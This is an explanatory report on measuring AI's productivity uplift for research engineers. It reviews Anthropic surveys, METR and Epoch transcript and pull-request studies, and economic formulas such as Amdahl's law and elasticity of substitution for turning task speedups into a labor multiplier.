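Anthropic's surveys cover the people whose productivity matters most for models of AI research. In 2025, when Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were its most capable models, Anthropic asked 132 of its engineers and researchers how Claude affected their productivity. The *Claude at Work Survey* offered bands such as "I get 20-40% more done in the same time". Later estimates come from system cards, the documents Anthropic publishes about a new model's abilities and risks. The table gives their percentage gains as multipliers.

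| Model | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18, mostly heavy users | 2x | 3.2x |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16, from a wider range of jobs | 2x | 2.5x |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 130 | not reported | about 4x (geometric) |

For Opus 4.5, Anthropic recruited participants mainly from the 30 employees who used Claude Code most. They spent over two hours testing the model on their own research tasks and taking notes before estimating their gains. Their estimates are therefore more careful than answers to a quick poll, but the heaviest users of a tool probably gain more from it than their colleagues. The system card calls the result a productivity improvement. The LessWrong user wunan, in *wunan's shortform*, interpreted it as the much stronger claim that research itself went two to three times as fast.

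Anthropic surveyed a broader group for Opus 4.6, including people who maintain infrastructure. The 16 respondents estimated gains of 30% to 700%. With so few responses, a single answer of 700% accounts for 44 percentage points of the 152% mean, and removing it would lower the mean multiplier from 2.5x to about 2.2x. The median stayed at 2x, but the drop in heavy users could have hidden an increase from the newer model.

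The same survey shows how much answers can change when someone checks them. Five of the 16 respondents initially said that Opus 4.6 could already replace an entry-level researcher, or could do so after three months of work on its tools. When Anthropic contacted them, each either turned out to have had an easier or different standard in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection. The system card mentions no such follow-up on the productivity estimates. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic gave METR the list of survey questions, but in a document that other readers cannot see.

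The best-known figure, which Cunningham and colleagues used in their rough calibration, is for Mythos Preview. Anthropic asked technical staff how much the model raised their productivity compared with having no AI. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean "on the order of 4×". A geometric mean is the nth root of the product of n answers, so answers of 2 and 8 give 4, while their ordinary average is 5. METR describes the exercise as a Slack poll of 130 people.

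Anthropic said it took the figure seriously, but warned that productivity on individual tasks doesn't translate one-for-one into research progress. It put the model's effect on overall progress below 2x. In the first weeks with Mythos Preview, staff claimed several times that it had independently produced a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up and found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind. It checked only positive claims, so it would have missed any contributions that people underrated.

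Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that "productivity uplift" could mean several very different things. It could mean that AI helps as much as having every employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings, or as much as quadrupling the staff. It could also mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. This last claim is much weaker, because without AI people would have done different work. The post describes a 4x gain in the first sense as very unlikely and gives low-confidence guesses of 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone, informed partly by conversations with Anthropic employees.

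*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* also appeared on LessWrong, where its author later welcomed the additional poll details that Anthropic had published in the Claude Opus 4.7 system card. One commenter divided the 4x by the 2.52x mean for Opus 4.6 and concluded that Mythos improved productivity by 59% more. That compares a geometric mean with an arithmetic mean, which is always higher when answers vary, and the two surveys also asked different people. Another commenter suggested that people who have just received a new model tend to think of the tasks it has sped up and haven't yet noticed which tasks now hold them back. If so, a poll taken soon after a model arrives will overstate its effect on productivity.

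Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in February 2026 that coding models gave "maybe, I don't know, a 15-20% total factor speed up". Anthropic published the 2x median for Opus 4.6 the same month. Both figures can be right if Amodei meant the company's overall progress, which also depends on compute and on work that AI barely helps with.

### Estimating unaided time from transcripts

Coding agents keep a transcript of every session, with the user's messages, the agent's actions and the resulting code. In a pilot at METR, Amy Deng used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven technical staff produced in January 2026. For each person and day, Deng divided the time the work would have taken without AI by the time the person spent on it with AI.

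GPT-4o condensed the long transcripts while keeping the code changes. GPT-5 then identified which requests had succeeded and estimated how long that work would have taken an experienced engineer who knew the project fully. Deng told GPT-5 to give no credit for rejected or abandoned work, setting up agents, or fixing trivial bugs that the agent had introduced.

Deng measured time spent with AI by counting the ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message. Someone who typed messages in 12 windows was counted as working two hours, and if GPT-5 estimated that the same work would take eight hours without AI, the result for that day was 4x. A window counted only once even if several agents were running, which avoids the confusion over parallel work in METR's second trial. The method still makes errors in both directions. It counts half an hour spent reading an agent's code without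 typing as zero, and a ten-second message as ten minutes.

The seven people's savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x. The person with the largest saving averaged 2.3 main agents running at once, while the other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. Running more agents may have caused the larger saving, but with so few people, the difference could easily be due to something else about how that person worked.

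Deng checked GPT-5's estimates against 34 estimates by METR staff. GPT-5's were usually within a factor of two or three, and more often too high than too low. With errors that large, the method can't distinguish 3x from 6x, but Deng thinks it can distinguish 1x from 10x or 100x. Several staff also estimated their own speedup at the end of a day's work, and all their estimates were lower than those from the transcripts. So engineers' own estimates aren't always the highest, though here both sets could be too high.

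Deng calls the results a "soft upper bound" on each person's real productivity gain. They are an upper bound partly because the transcripts include only work that people chose to do with Claude Code. Someone who gains 4x during four hours of coding and then spends four hours in meetings gets 2.5 times as much done over the whole day. People would also have skipped some of the coding without AI, and specialists would have done the rest faster than the generic engineer assumed in GPT-5's estimates. The bound is soft because AI could in principle help more with work outside Claude Code, although Deng thinks this unlikely for these seven people.

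### Days with more than 24 hours of work

Epoch AI adapted the method to study 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public Codex repository. For each pull request merged between April 2025 and June 2026, three models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) estimated how long the work would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. Epoch divided the middle estimate evenly among the days on which the contributor had made the commits, then added up each person's hours for each day.

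| Quarter | Days of work by contributors | At least 12 hours | At least 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

Nobody can do 24 hours of unaided work in a day, so a rise in the share of days with that much output suggests a growing speedup. The share rose from about 1% in late 2025 to 8% in the spring of 2026, a comparison based on hundreds of days in each period. The rise from the first figure, 2%, to 8% is less well supported, because the 2% represents only two days of work and the share fell before it rose.

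The three models ranked the pull requests in almost the same order, but for a typical one the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. This matters a lot for a fixed threshold, because if the true times were half of Epoch's estimates, a day estimated at 24 hours of unaided work would contain only 12, which is long but possible. The method can also make ordinary days look impossible. An engineer who works on a change for three days and commits it all on the third will appear to have done everything that day. Epoch had no independent record of working days to check for this.

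The shares can't be turned into a productivity multiplier, because Epoch didn't know how many hours anyone worked. Even in spring 2026, three quarters of the days contained less than 12 hours of estimated work, which is one and a half eight-hour days. The engineers may also have done work that never reached the public repository, in which case the estimates understate their output. Epoch calls its figures an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built differently.

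### Correcting for overestimation

In METR's 2025 trial, developers thought AI had cut their time by 20% when it had actually added 19%, an error of about 40 percentage points. METR knows of no other study that has compared self-reports with measurements for the same people on the same measure. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion proposed adjusting the Mythos poll by the gap in METR's trial, which he thought would bring the poll's 4x figure down to perhaps 1.5x at most.

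The answer depends heavily on how one makes the correction. A 4x speedup is a time saving of 75%, and subtracting 40 points leaves 35%, or a multiplier of about 1.5. But the developers' error was also about 40 points when expressed as speed, since they believed AI made them 25% faster and it made them 16% slower. Subtracting 40 points from a 300% gain leaves 260%, or a multiplier of 3.6. A third option is to divide 4 by the factor by which the developers overestimated their speed, which is 1.25/0.84, or about 1.5. That gives 2.7. The trial's results don't favor any of the three methods. The first also has the absurd consequence that no survey could produce a corrected multiplier above 2.5, because a time saving can't exceed 100%.

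The 40-point estimate is uncertain. The confidence interval for the measured slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so the average error could plausibly have been between 22 and 59 points. The estimate also comes from 16 developers who mostly used an AI code editor on projects they knew very well. A researcher who directs several agents on unfamiliar code may misjudge the benefit by more or by less. People have also had time to learn about the perception gap, and METR's staff may already have adjusted their answers for it. If so, correcting those answers again would count the same error twice. METR's second trial could have updated the estimate, but it lost many of the developers who expected the most from AI.

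Given the 2025 result, self-reports are probably too high by an unknown amount, but they can still be used to estimate a trend if the bias stays about the same. In METR's survey, the median respondent estimated the value multiplier at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, an increase of 54%. If people always overestimate by a factor of 1.5, the true multipliers are about 0.87 and 1.33, which is still an increase of 54%. If they always overestimate by a fixed amount, the multiplier still rises by 0.7, but the percentage increase is different.

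It is harder to establish whether the bias is constant. Respondents gave the 2025 figure from memory a year later, and anyone impressed by the newest agents might have remembered the older tools as worse than they seemed at the time. METR points out that the figure is close to what developers in its 2025 trial expected, which is some evidence that respondents remembered their earlier impressions correctly, but not that those impressions were accurate. Comparing Anthropic's surveys is riskier, because the company changed both whom it surveyed and how it averaged their answers.

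Epoch used the same three models to assess every pull request, which is an advantage, but a constant error in their estimates would still affect the size of the trend. From late 2025 to spring 2026, the share of days estimated to contain more than 24 hours of unaided work rose about eightfold, while the share above 12 hours rose less than fourfold. If the models overestimate by a factor of two, the eightfold rise applies to days with more than 12 hours of unaided work, and the share of days that truly exceed 24 hours may have grown at a different rate.

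METR wants to survey the same people again, which could show whether their forecasts match what they later report. The median respondent predicted a value multiplier of 2.5 for March 2027. The forecasts and later reports could match and still both be too high. To address this, METR also suggests taking some respondents' AI tools away for a month, so that their answers about what the tools are worth have real consequences.

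## From time saved on tasks to a multiplier on labor

Even if the measurements so far were exactly right, they would show only how much faster a laboratory's engineers finish certain tasks. The labor-equivalent multiplier also depends on how much of the working week those tasks fill, what people do with the time they save, and whether the finished work is as good as before.

### Weighting by time

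The simplest conversion holds the mix of tasks fixed. If AI speeds up a share s of someone's working time by a factor of b and leaves the rest alone, the multiplier for the whole job is:

$$M = \frac{1}{(1-s) + s/b}$$

The denominator is the time the same work takes with AI, as a fraction of the time it took before. If an engineer spends half the week coding and now codes five times as fast, the same work takes 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 of a week, so the multiplier is 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67. Computer scientists call this relationship Amdahl's law. M cannot exceed 1/(1−s), however large b becomes, because the rest of the work still takes as long as before.

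| Share of time AI affects | 2x faster | 5x faster | 10x faster | Instant (the ceiling) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.14 | 1.25 | 1.29 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 75% | 1.60 | 2.50 | 3.08 | 4 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 3.57 | 5.26 | 10 |

The ceiling can be used to check large claims. On a fixed mix of work, a multiplier of 4 is possible only if AI helps with tasks that previously took at least three quarters of people's time. Anthropic had Claude estimate how programmers divide their time, and the estimates were 23% for writing and maintaining code and 15% for analyzing and rewriting programs. Doing all the writing and maintaining instantly would give a multiplier of 1.30, and doing the analyzing and rewriting instantly as well would raise it to 1.61. These shares are a language model's guesses about an average programmer, so they are only a rough guide to work at an AI laboratory.

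The time needed to check the result also limits the speedup within a single task. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo 2026) calculates this limit for GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks. An expert takes 404 minutes on an average task and 109 minutes to review a draft, while GPT-5 produces a draft in about 4.5 minutes. If the expert reviews every draft, the speed multiplier can't exceed 404/113.5, or about 3.6, even if no draft needs fixing. If the expert also redoes the 61% of drafts that reviewers did not prefer to a human expert's work, the multiplier falls to 1.12. OpenAI's announced figure of roughly 100 times faster includes only the model's own time.

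The multiplier also depends on the type of average. METR's 2025 trial estimated a time ratio of 1.19 from a regression on the logarithm of time, which describes a typical task. A production function needs total hours, in which long tasks count for more. Lijo reanalyzed the same 246 tasks and found that AI raised total hours by 24%, which gives a multiplier of 0.81 instead of 0.84. For the returning developers in METR's second trial, AI saved 25% of total hours, compared with 18% for a typical task, which gives a multiplier of 1.33 instead of 1.22. Both differences are small compared with the margins of error.

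The multiplier also depends on whether a researcher measures s before or after people start using AI. METR (2026) arrived at 2.5x for half a day of coding at 4x and half a day of meetings because that work would have taken 16 + 4 = 20 hours without AI, instead of 8. Entering s = 0.5 and b = 4 in the formula gives only 1.6x, because the formula requires the share of time before AI. Coding would have taken 16 of the 20 hours without AI, so s should be 0.8. If the person spent half of each day coding before AI, then 2.5x describes a different mix of work from the one they did then.

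### Old tasks, new tasks and value

People change their mix of work when AI speeds up part of it, so *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of uplift. Uplift on old tasks is the time people's original mix of tasks takes without AI, divided by the time it takes with AI. Uplift on new tasks is the same ratio for the mix they choose once they have AI. Uplift in value is how much more their output is worth after they have rearranged their time.

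In symbols, task j takes t⁰ units of time without AI and t¹ with it. A person completes x⁰ of that task in a period without AI and x¹ in an equally long period with it, and u is the value of everything they complete:

$$U_{\text{old}} = \frac{\sum_j t^0_j x^0_j}{\sum_j t^1_j x^0_j} \qquad U_{\text{value}} = \frac{u(x^1)}{u(x^0)} \qquad U_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sum_j t^0_j x^1_j}{\sum_j t^1_j x^1_j}$$

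Under certain assumptions, uplift in value lies between the other two:

$$U_{\text{old}} \le U_{\text{value}} \le U_{\text{new}}$$

The lower bound holds because people with AI could always keep their old mix of tasks. If AI let them complete that mix 1.5 times as fast, they could do 1.5 times as much of each task and produce 1.5 times the value. They would choose a different mix only if it produced at least as much value.

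The upper bound depends on how long the new mix of tasks would take without AI. If it would take three times as long, a person without AI could do a third of it in the available time and produce a third of its value. Before AI, they chose a different mix, so that mix must have been worth at least a third as much as the new one. The new mix is therefore worth at most three times as much as the old one. Economists have used the same reasoning since 1924 to put limits on changes in the cost of living.

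METR illustrates the inequality with an engineer who splits an eight-hour day evenly between documents and pull requests. AI speeds up only the pull requests. The value of a day's work is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests, so an even split is best with or without AI.

| | Pull requests 2x as fast | Pull requests 5x as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Time per pull request, without and with AI | 1 hour, ½ hour | 5 hours, 1 hour |
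| A day's work without AI | 4 documents, 4 pull requests | 4 documents, 0.8 pull requests |
| A day's work with AI | 4 documents, 8 pull requests | 4 documents, 4 pull requests |
| Uplift on old tasks | 8/6 = 1.33 | 8/4.8 = 1.67 |
| Uplift in value | 1.41 | 2.24 |
| Uplift on new tasks | 12/8 = 1.5 | 24/8 = 3 |

When AI doubles the speed of pull requests, the three figures are close enough that a modeler could use any of them. At a fivefold speedup, the highest is nearly twice the lowest, so confusing them causes a much larger error with agents than it did with code completion.

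In both columns, uplift in value is exactly the geometric mean of the other two figures. This follows from METR's choice of value function, but the geometric mean is a reasonable starting point for anyone who has estimates of both bounds and no measure of value.

Uplift in value is the closest of the three to a labor-equivalent multiplier. Cunningham and Whitfill also define it in terms of time, as how many times as long people would need without AI to produce work as valuable as what they now produce with it. If extra staff can supply the extra hours, this ratio is how many times as much unassisted labor the laboratory would need.

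### When the inequality fails

The proof assumes that people divide their time to maximize value, that they know how much AI speeds up each task, and that doing twice as much of everything doubles the value.

The developers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down, so they would not have met the requirement of accurate beliefs. Suppose AI makes the engineer's one-hour pull requests take 19% longer, but the engineer thinks it makes them faster and moves from four hours of pull requests a day to six. Uplift on the old tasks is 0.91. On the new tasks it is 0.88, because more of the day goes to the work AI slows down. Uplift in value is only 0.79, because the engineer also writes too few documents.

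METR lists other complications. People may use AI on a task to learn how to use it, even if it doesn't save time yet. It is hard to give employees an incentive to maximize their productivity. There is also no standard way to divide work into tasks, so two researchers could divide the same week's work differently and get different answers.

The value of research may not grow in proportion to the number of tasks done, since a second experiment on a question usually teaches less than the first. The upper bound on the labor-equivalent multiplier still holds in that case, and even if people misjudge their tools. A team's AI-assisted output could be reproduced by doing exactly the same tasks by hand, so the unassisted labor required can't exceed the labor those tasks would take by hand. If there is a more efficient way to produce the same value without AI, the true multiplier is lower. The lower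 bound is less secure because it depends on people using AI well.

### Cadillac tasks

The upper bound can be far too high to be useful. Cunningham and Whitfill call tasks "Cadillac tasks" if people do a lot of them only because AI has made them quick. The name comes from an analogy in which AI lets people buy a Cadillac for the price of a Toyota, without making every car cheaper. Someone who switches from a Toyota to a Cadillac is better off, but by less than the difference between the old prices.

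One of the two started building personal apps with Claude Code when Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one from a single request. Earlier tools had also made apps quicker to build, but not enough for him to bother. A project that would once have taken months now took minutes, which felt like a huge productivity gain. But he had built almost no apps before, so they can't have been worth months of his time.

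*LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham 2026), a draft on the economics of time savings, gives another example. Cunningham imagines spending five minutes a day using ChatGPT for literature reviews that would take him eight hours by hand. Uplift on new tasks is about 2, since he appears to do 16 hours of work in an eight-hour day. Uplift on old tasks is 1 if he did no such reviews before. If a review is worth as much to him as 15 minutes of his other work, uplift in value is 1.02.

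Some evidence suggests that people often use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. METR cites an internal Anthropic survey in which staff said they would not otherwise have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work. In METR's own transcript pilot, one employee would have skipped 3.5 of 8 pull requests without AI, and these accounted for about 47% of the estimated unaided time. If that work had no value, the time saving would shrink from a factor of 4 to about 2.1. The assumption of no value is extreme and the data come from one person, but the example shows how large the correction could be.

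If people skipped a task before AI, that shows only that the task was worth less than the time it would have taken. A debugging tool that takes 40 hours to build by hand might be worth 30 hours of other work, so an engineer who gets it from an agent in one hour gains the equivalent of 29 hours. Cadillac tasks are a good reason to distrust large time savings, but they don't justify valuing all new work at zero.

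### How easily tasks replace one another

The elasticity of substitution between tasks, e, measures how easily more of the work that AI speeds up can make up for less of the rest. Cunningham gives a formula for the whole-job multiplier, where s is the share of time before AI:

$$M = \left[(1-s) + s\,b^{\,e-1}\right]^{1/(e-1)}$$

At e = 0, tasks are useful only in fixed proportions, and the formula reduces to Amdahl's law. As e approaches 1, people keep spending the same share of their time on each kind of task, and the multiplier approaches b to the power s. As e grows without limit, any task can replace any other, so people spend all their time on the tasks that AI speeds up, and the multiplier approaches b.

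The table shows the multiplier when AI makes 10% of someone's work five times as fast. The multiplier depends on whether that 10% is the share of their time before or after they start using AI.

| Elasticity between tasks | 10% of time before AI | 10% of time after AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.09 | 1.40 |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.26 |
| 1 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 1.09 |
| Unlimited | 5 | not possible |

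The two columns change in opposite directions. If tasks are useful only in fixed proportions and the ones AI speeds up take 10% of the week now, they must have taken about 36% before, so AI has saved a lot of time. With an elasticity of 2, they took only about 2% before, and most of the work now done on them is new.

A researcher who knows both shares can calculate the elasticity. For example, if a fivefold speedup raises the share of time on a task from 10% to 20%, the elasticity is about 1.5 and the multiplier about 1.26. Time diaries from before and after a team adopts a new tool would therefore be very useful, although other changes in the team's work could also alter the shares.

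Without such data, modelers borrow a value for the elasticity between tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that calibrated models of AI-driven growth set it at 0.5 to 0.67, drawing on economy-wide estimates of how easily capital replaces labor. The paper itself uses 0.61 for research tasks, with a range from 0 to 0.83. Economy-wide estimates are weak evidence of how well extra code makes up for less time spent designing experiments.

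For present-day speedups, the choice of elasticity within that range makes little difference. If AI makes half the week's work five times as fast, the multiplier is 1.91 at an elasticity of 0.5 and 2.01 at 0.67, compared with 1.67 for a fixed mix of tasks. The choice matters much more in forecasts with larger speedups. If AI did that half instantly, the multiplier would reach a ceiling of 2 for a fixed mix, 4 at an elasticity of 0.5 and about 8 at 0.67. There would be no ceiling at an elasticity of 1 or above.

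Cunningham also warns against assuming a constant elasticity when time savings are large. People may ignore a task until the time it takes falls below some threshold and then do a great deal of it, as with the personal apps. Estimating the gain properly would require knowing how much of the task people choose to do as the time it takes falls from its original level to its new one.

### Hulten's approximation and the Claude estimate

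Hulten's theorem offers a way around the elasticity when improvements are small. If AI makes 10% of the work 1% faster, output rises by about 0.1%, whatever the elasticity. For larger improvements, economists often multiply the share of time by the logarithm of the speedup:

$$\ln M \approx s \ln b$$

This is the formula for an elasticity of 1, so using it for a large speedup means assuming that people's time shares stay constant.

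Tamkin and McCrory (2025) used this approximation at Anthropic to estimate the effect of AI on US labor productivity. They had Claude read 100,000 conversations from its chat service and estimate how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long it took with AI. By these estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and AI reduced the time by about 80%, a speed multiplier of 5. They matched the conversations to O*NET, a US database of the tasks in each occupation, and weighted each task by its share of working time and wages. They assumed no gain on tasks that did not appear in the conversations.

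METR summarizes the calculation as a fivefold speedup on 11% of work, which gives 0.11 × ln 5, or about 17%. More exactly, the logarithm of the multiplier is 0.177, so the multiplier is 1.19. Spread over ten years, 0.177 comes to the 1.8% a year that Anthropic published. With a fixed mix of tasks, the same inputs would give a multiplier of 1.10.

METR thinks the estimate is probably too high, even though taking the weights from old tasks could make it too low. METR's reason is that the fivefold speedup applies to the particular requests people brought to Claude, while the 11% covers whole groups of tasks. For example, Claude may make translating a paragraph five times as fast without speeding up all of a translator's work by that much. People may also do more of the tasks that suit Claude while spending the same total time on the group.

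The error could be very large. If only a tenth of the time in each group goes to the kind of work people bring to Claude, a fivefold speedup on that work makes the whole group 1.09 times as fast, and the gain across the economy falls from 19% to about 1%. The true fraction is unknown, so the estimate is not a reliable upper or lower bound. The same problem arises when a modeler multiplies the speedup in coding transcripts by the share of time that engineers spend coding.

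A follow-up, *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026), varied the elasticity of substitution between tasks within an occupation. The implied gain was 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points a year at an elasticity of 0.5, 1.8 points at an elasticity of 1, and 2.2 to 2.6 points at an elasticity of 1.5. Reducing each time saving by Claude's estimated failure rate lowered the 1.8-point gain to between 1.0 and 1.2 points.

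The follow-up doesn't independently confirm the original 1.8 points. Appel and colleagues counted only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in a million conversations, and they chose this cutoff because it reproduced the earlier result. A cutoff of 15 would have raised the figure to about 5 points. They also still analyzed whole O*NET tasks, so METR's criticism applies to their estimates.

### Faster work can be worse work

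A time saving is a gain in labor only if the work is equally good. Lijo proposes reporting the time saved together with the change in the share of finished work that contains a defect. Dividing the minutes saved per task by the extra defects per task gives the time spent on each extra defect that would cancel the saving. If a tool saves 18 minutes a task but adds three defects per hundred tasks, it saves time overall only if each extra defect takes less than 600 minutes to deal with later.

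In one of his examples, management consultants used GPT-4 on a task that researchers had chosen because the model handled it badly. Without AI, the consultants took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. With GPT-4 and some training in prompting, they took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. The speed multiplier is 1.44, but the time per correct answer was almost the same, at about 45 minutes without AI and 44 with it. That comparison leaves out any harm from wrong answers. In AI research, an unnoticed bug can waste an expensive experiment and send a team in the wrong direction.

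The bias can also go the other way, if engineers use the time AI saves to write better tests or documentation.

### Working time and elapsed time

Labor in a production function is a quantity of work over a period, so the relevant measure of a task is the attention it takes, not the time it takes to finish. Suppose an engineer supervises four agents on four tasks, each of which would take an hour by hand. Each agent also needs an hour, including 15 minutes of the engineer's attention. No task finishes sooner than it would have by hand, but the engineer completes four tasks in an hour instead of one.

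An engineer can run several tasks at once only if the tasks are independent. If each task depends on the result of the one before, the engineer has to do them in order and gains only some free time. Research includes both kinds of work. A team can test several unrelated ideas at once, but it usually has to track down a fault in a training run one step at a time. Elapsed time therefore understates the gain on independent tasks, and attention time overstates it on dependent ones.

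Using coding agents more doesn't produce a proportional increase in output. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) followed 404 engineers at JetBrains for five weeks and compared their commits with the number of tokens their coding agents used. When an engineer's token use doubled from one week to another, their commits rose by only about 10%. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, engineers at the 90th percentile of token use used 39 to 240 times as many tokens as those at the 10th.

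These are associations, and a difficult week might both require more tokens and produce fewer commits. Commits also leave out much of what agents do. In a company survey of technical staff, 89% of the evaluations of agents came from respondents who had used the agent that week for something other than writing code, such as research or planning. Still, a modeler shouldn't treat the amount of computation agents use as a measure of the labor they add.

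### One person at double speed and two people

A multiplier of 2 for one person is in some ways better than a second employee, because the company doesn't have to recruit anyone and one person doesn't need to explain the project to another. Anthropic mentions the work of hiring and communicating context as a reason its own estimate might be too low.

This difference can be large because working in parallel wastes some effort, which λ represents in the research production function. If λ is 0.5 and compute is not a constraint, doubling the staff multiplies progress by only 1.41. Making every researcher twice as fast at everything, including thinking and talking to colleagues, would double progress, because it adds no further duplication. A laboratory would need four times as many unassisted researchers to double its progress.

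Current tools speed up only some tasks, which favors adding a second engineer over doubling one engineer's output. An engineer whose multiplier of 2 comes from doing half the job almost instantly still has only one person's time for the other half. Two engineers have twice as much time for the whole job, and they can check each other's work and bring different knowledge to a problem. A laboratory that is short of code may do better with the faster engineer, but one that is short of people who can judge which experiments are worth running does better with two.

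### What each kind of study estimates

The table applies these distinctions to the main kinds of study. "Too high" means that using the figure as a labor-equivalent multiplier would probably overstate the labor that AI adds. The directions of bias are judgments about a typical study, and chance could outweigh the bias in any single study.

| Study type | Example | What it estimates | Likely error as a labor-equivalent multiplier |
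|---|---|---|---|
| Timed set task | Peng and colleagues: 2.26 | Speedup on one task | Too high for a whole job, because the task suits the tool |
| Company trial counting pull requests | Cui and colleagues: 1.26 | Uplift in value, if pull requests measure value | Unclear: requests may shrink, but other gains go uncounted |
| Trial on tasks listed in advance, early 2025 | METR: 0.84 | Close to uplift on old tasks | Too low, because it leaves out gains from changing tasks |
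| Repeat of that trial, with newer tools | METR: 1.04 and 1.22 | A mix of old and new tasks, without those developers withheld | Too low |
| Records of code and commits | Demirer and colleagues: 2.8 for commits | Output at an early stage, after people change tasks | Too high, because much of the gain doesn't reach finished software |
| Records of releases | Demirer and colleagues: 1.3 | Output at a late stage, after people change tasks | Unclear: larger releases and unreleased work go uncounted, but extra releases may be worth little |
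| Survey about speed | METR: 3 | Close to uplift on new tasks | Too high |
| Survey about value | METR: 1.4 to 2 | Uplift in value | Probably too high, because people tend to overestimate |
| Transcripts of agent sessions | METR: 1.5 to 13 | Uplift on the new tasks people give to agents | Much too high, because it leaves out other work and counts Cadillac tasks in full |
| Chat conversations scaled up to whole occupations | Tamkin and McCrory: 1.19 | Speedup on new tasks, weighted by time on old ones | Probably too high |

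## How far trial tasks resemble machine-learning research engineering

Using any of these figures as a multiplier on research labor assumes that AI helps researchers about as much as it helped the programmers in the studies. Research engineers at AI companies write a lot of code, but they also run experiments that can take days, maintain large computer clusters and interpret the results. The randomized trials did not test this other work, so a modeler has to judge how closely it resembles the tasks in the trials.

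### What research engineers spend their time on

*Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) reports hour-long interviews with eight AI researchers and engineers, four of whom had helped develop large language models at leading companies or open-source projects. The interviewees described a loop of forming a hypothesis, designing an experiment, running it and analyzing the results. Most also spent time reading other people's work and talking to colleagues.

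Designing an experiment includes several kinds of programming, such as writing a prototype from scratch to test an idea in its simplest form or making an established system run faster. Debugging is a large part of both, and one participant expected to need about five rounds of it for a complex training method. Participants with small experiments hardly mentioned running them as a separate task. Two others described running experiments as substantial work. One of them kept a spreadsheet of training jobs and had to consult the scheduling system's documentation to submit them.

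Six participants stressed that planning was important, but their descriptions suggested it took little dedicated time. Engineering and debugging took much more time, although senior people did less of both as they moved into management.

Nobody in the interviews kept a time diary, and their rough estimates of how much time AI would save vary widely. Owen asked them about an AI that could carry out a well-defined experiment, such as replacing one component of a model and measuring the effect. *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024) reports that one participant said such an AI would automate 60% of their time, while another said it would save hours or days in a project of several months. If AI did this work instantly, the multiplier would be 2.5 for someone who spends 60% of their time on it and 1.03 for someone who spends two days of a 60-day project on it.

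More recent sources don't settle the question. METR's 2026 survey asked technical workers how they divided their time, but METR has not analyzed the answers. Impossible totals were by far the most common sign of bad data in the survey, which suggests that people find it hard to report how they divide their time. OpenAI has sorted its coding agents' activity into six phases of research. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work*, writing research and infrastructure code is by far the largest use, while Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that high-level planning is rare. These findings cover only the agents' activity, and researchers may spend their own time quite differently because they keep the work that agents do badly.

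Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists over sixty tasks at AI companies and rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works with little or no human involvement. The ratings are Epoch's judgments. To turn them into an average gain, a modeler would also need to know how long people spend on each task and how much time AI saves at each rating.

### Seven differences from the trials

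The table compares research engineering with the work in METR's 2025 trial of experienced open-source developers. The last column gives the likely effect of each difference on the gain from AI.

| | METR's 2025 trial | Research engineering | Gain in research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | About two hours | Many jobs of a few hours, within projects of months | Similar for single jobs, smaller for whole projects |
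| Codebase | Ten years old, 1.1 million lines on average | Small new prototypes and large shared systems | Larger for prototypes |
| Familiarity | Five years on the project on average | Often a new method or unfamiliar code | Larger |
| Goal | A task the developer had already defined | Often open-ended | Smaller |
| Quality standards | Strict review | Loose for one-off experiments, strict for shared systems | Larger for one-off experiments |
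| Cost of a wrong result | Tests or reviewers catch many errors | An unnoticed error can mislead a whole project | Smaller |
| Waiting | Little, since the trial did not count waiting for reviewers | Experiments can run for days | Larger per hour of attention, smaller in elapsed time |

Several of these directions would reverse if research engineering were compared with Peng and colleagues' web server task, since even a simple research prototype is unlikely to suit AI better than that task.

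The length of individual tasks seems to be the smallest difference. Clark (2026) argues in *Import AI 455* that much of an AI researcher's work consists of jobs that take a few hours, such as cleaning data and launching experiments, and that AI can now handle jobs of that length. But other obstacles remain. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that the company's agents succeed without help at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs but only 35% of tasks that involve launching them.

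The main argument for a larger gain in research is that the code is different. In METR's trial, developers' familiarity with the code and its strict standards limited AI's benefit, but neither applies to someone testing a new idea in a few hundred lines of throwaway code. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents have cut the work of testing some experimental tools from several days to one day.

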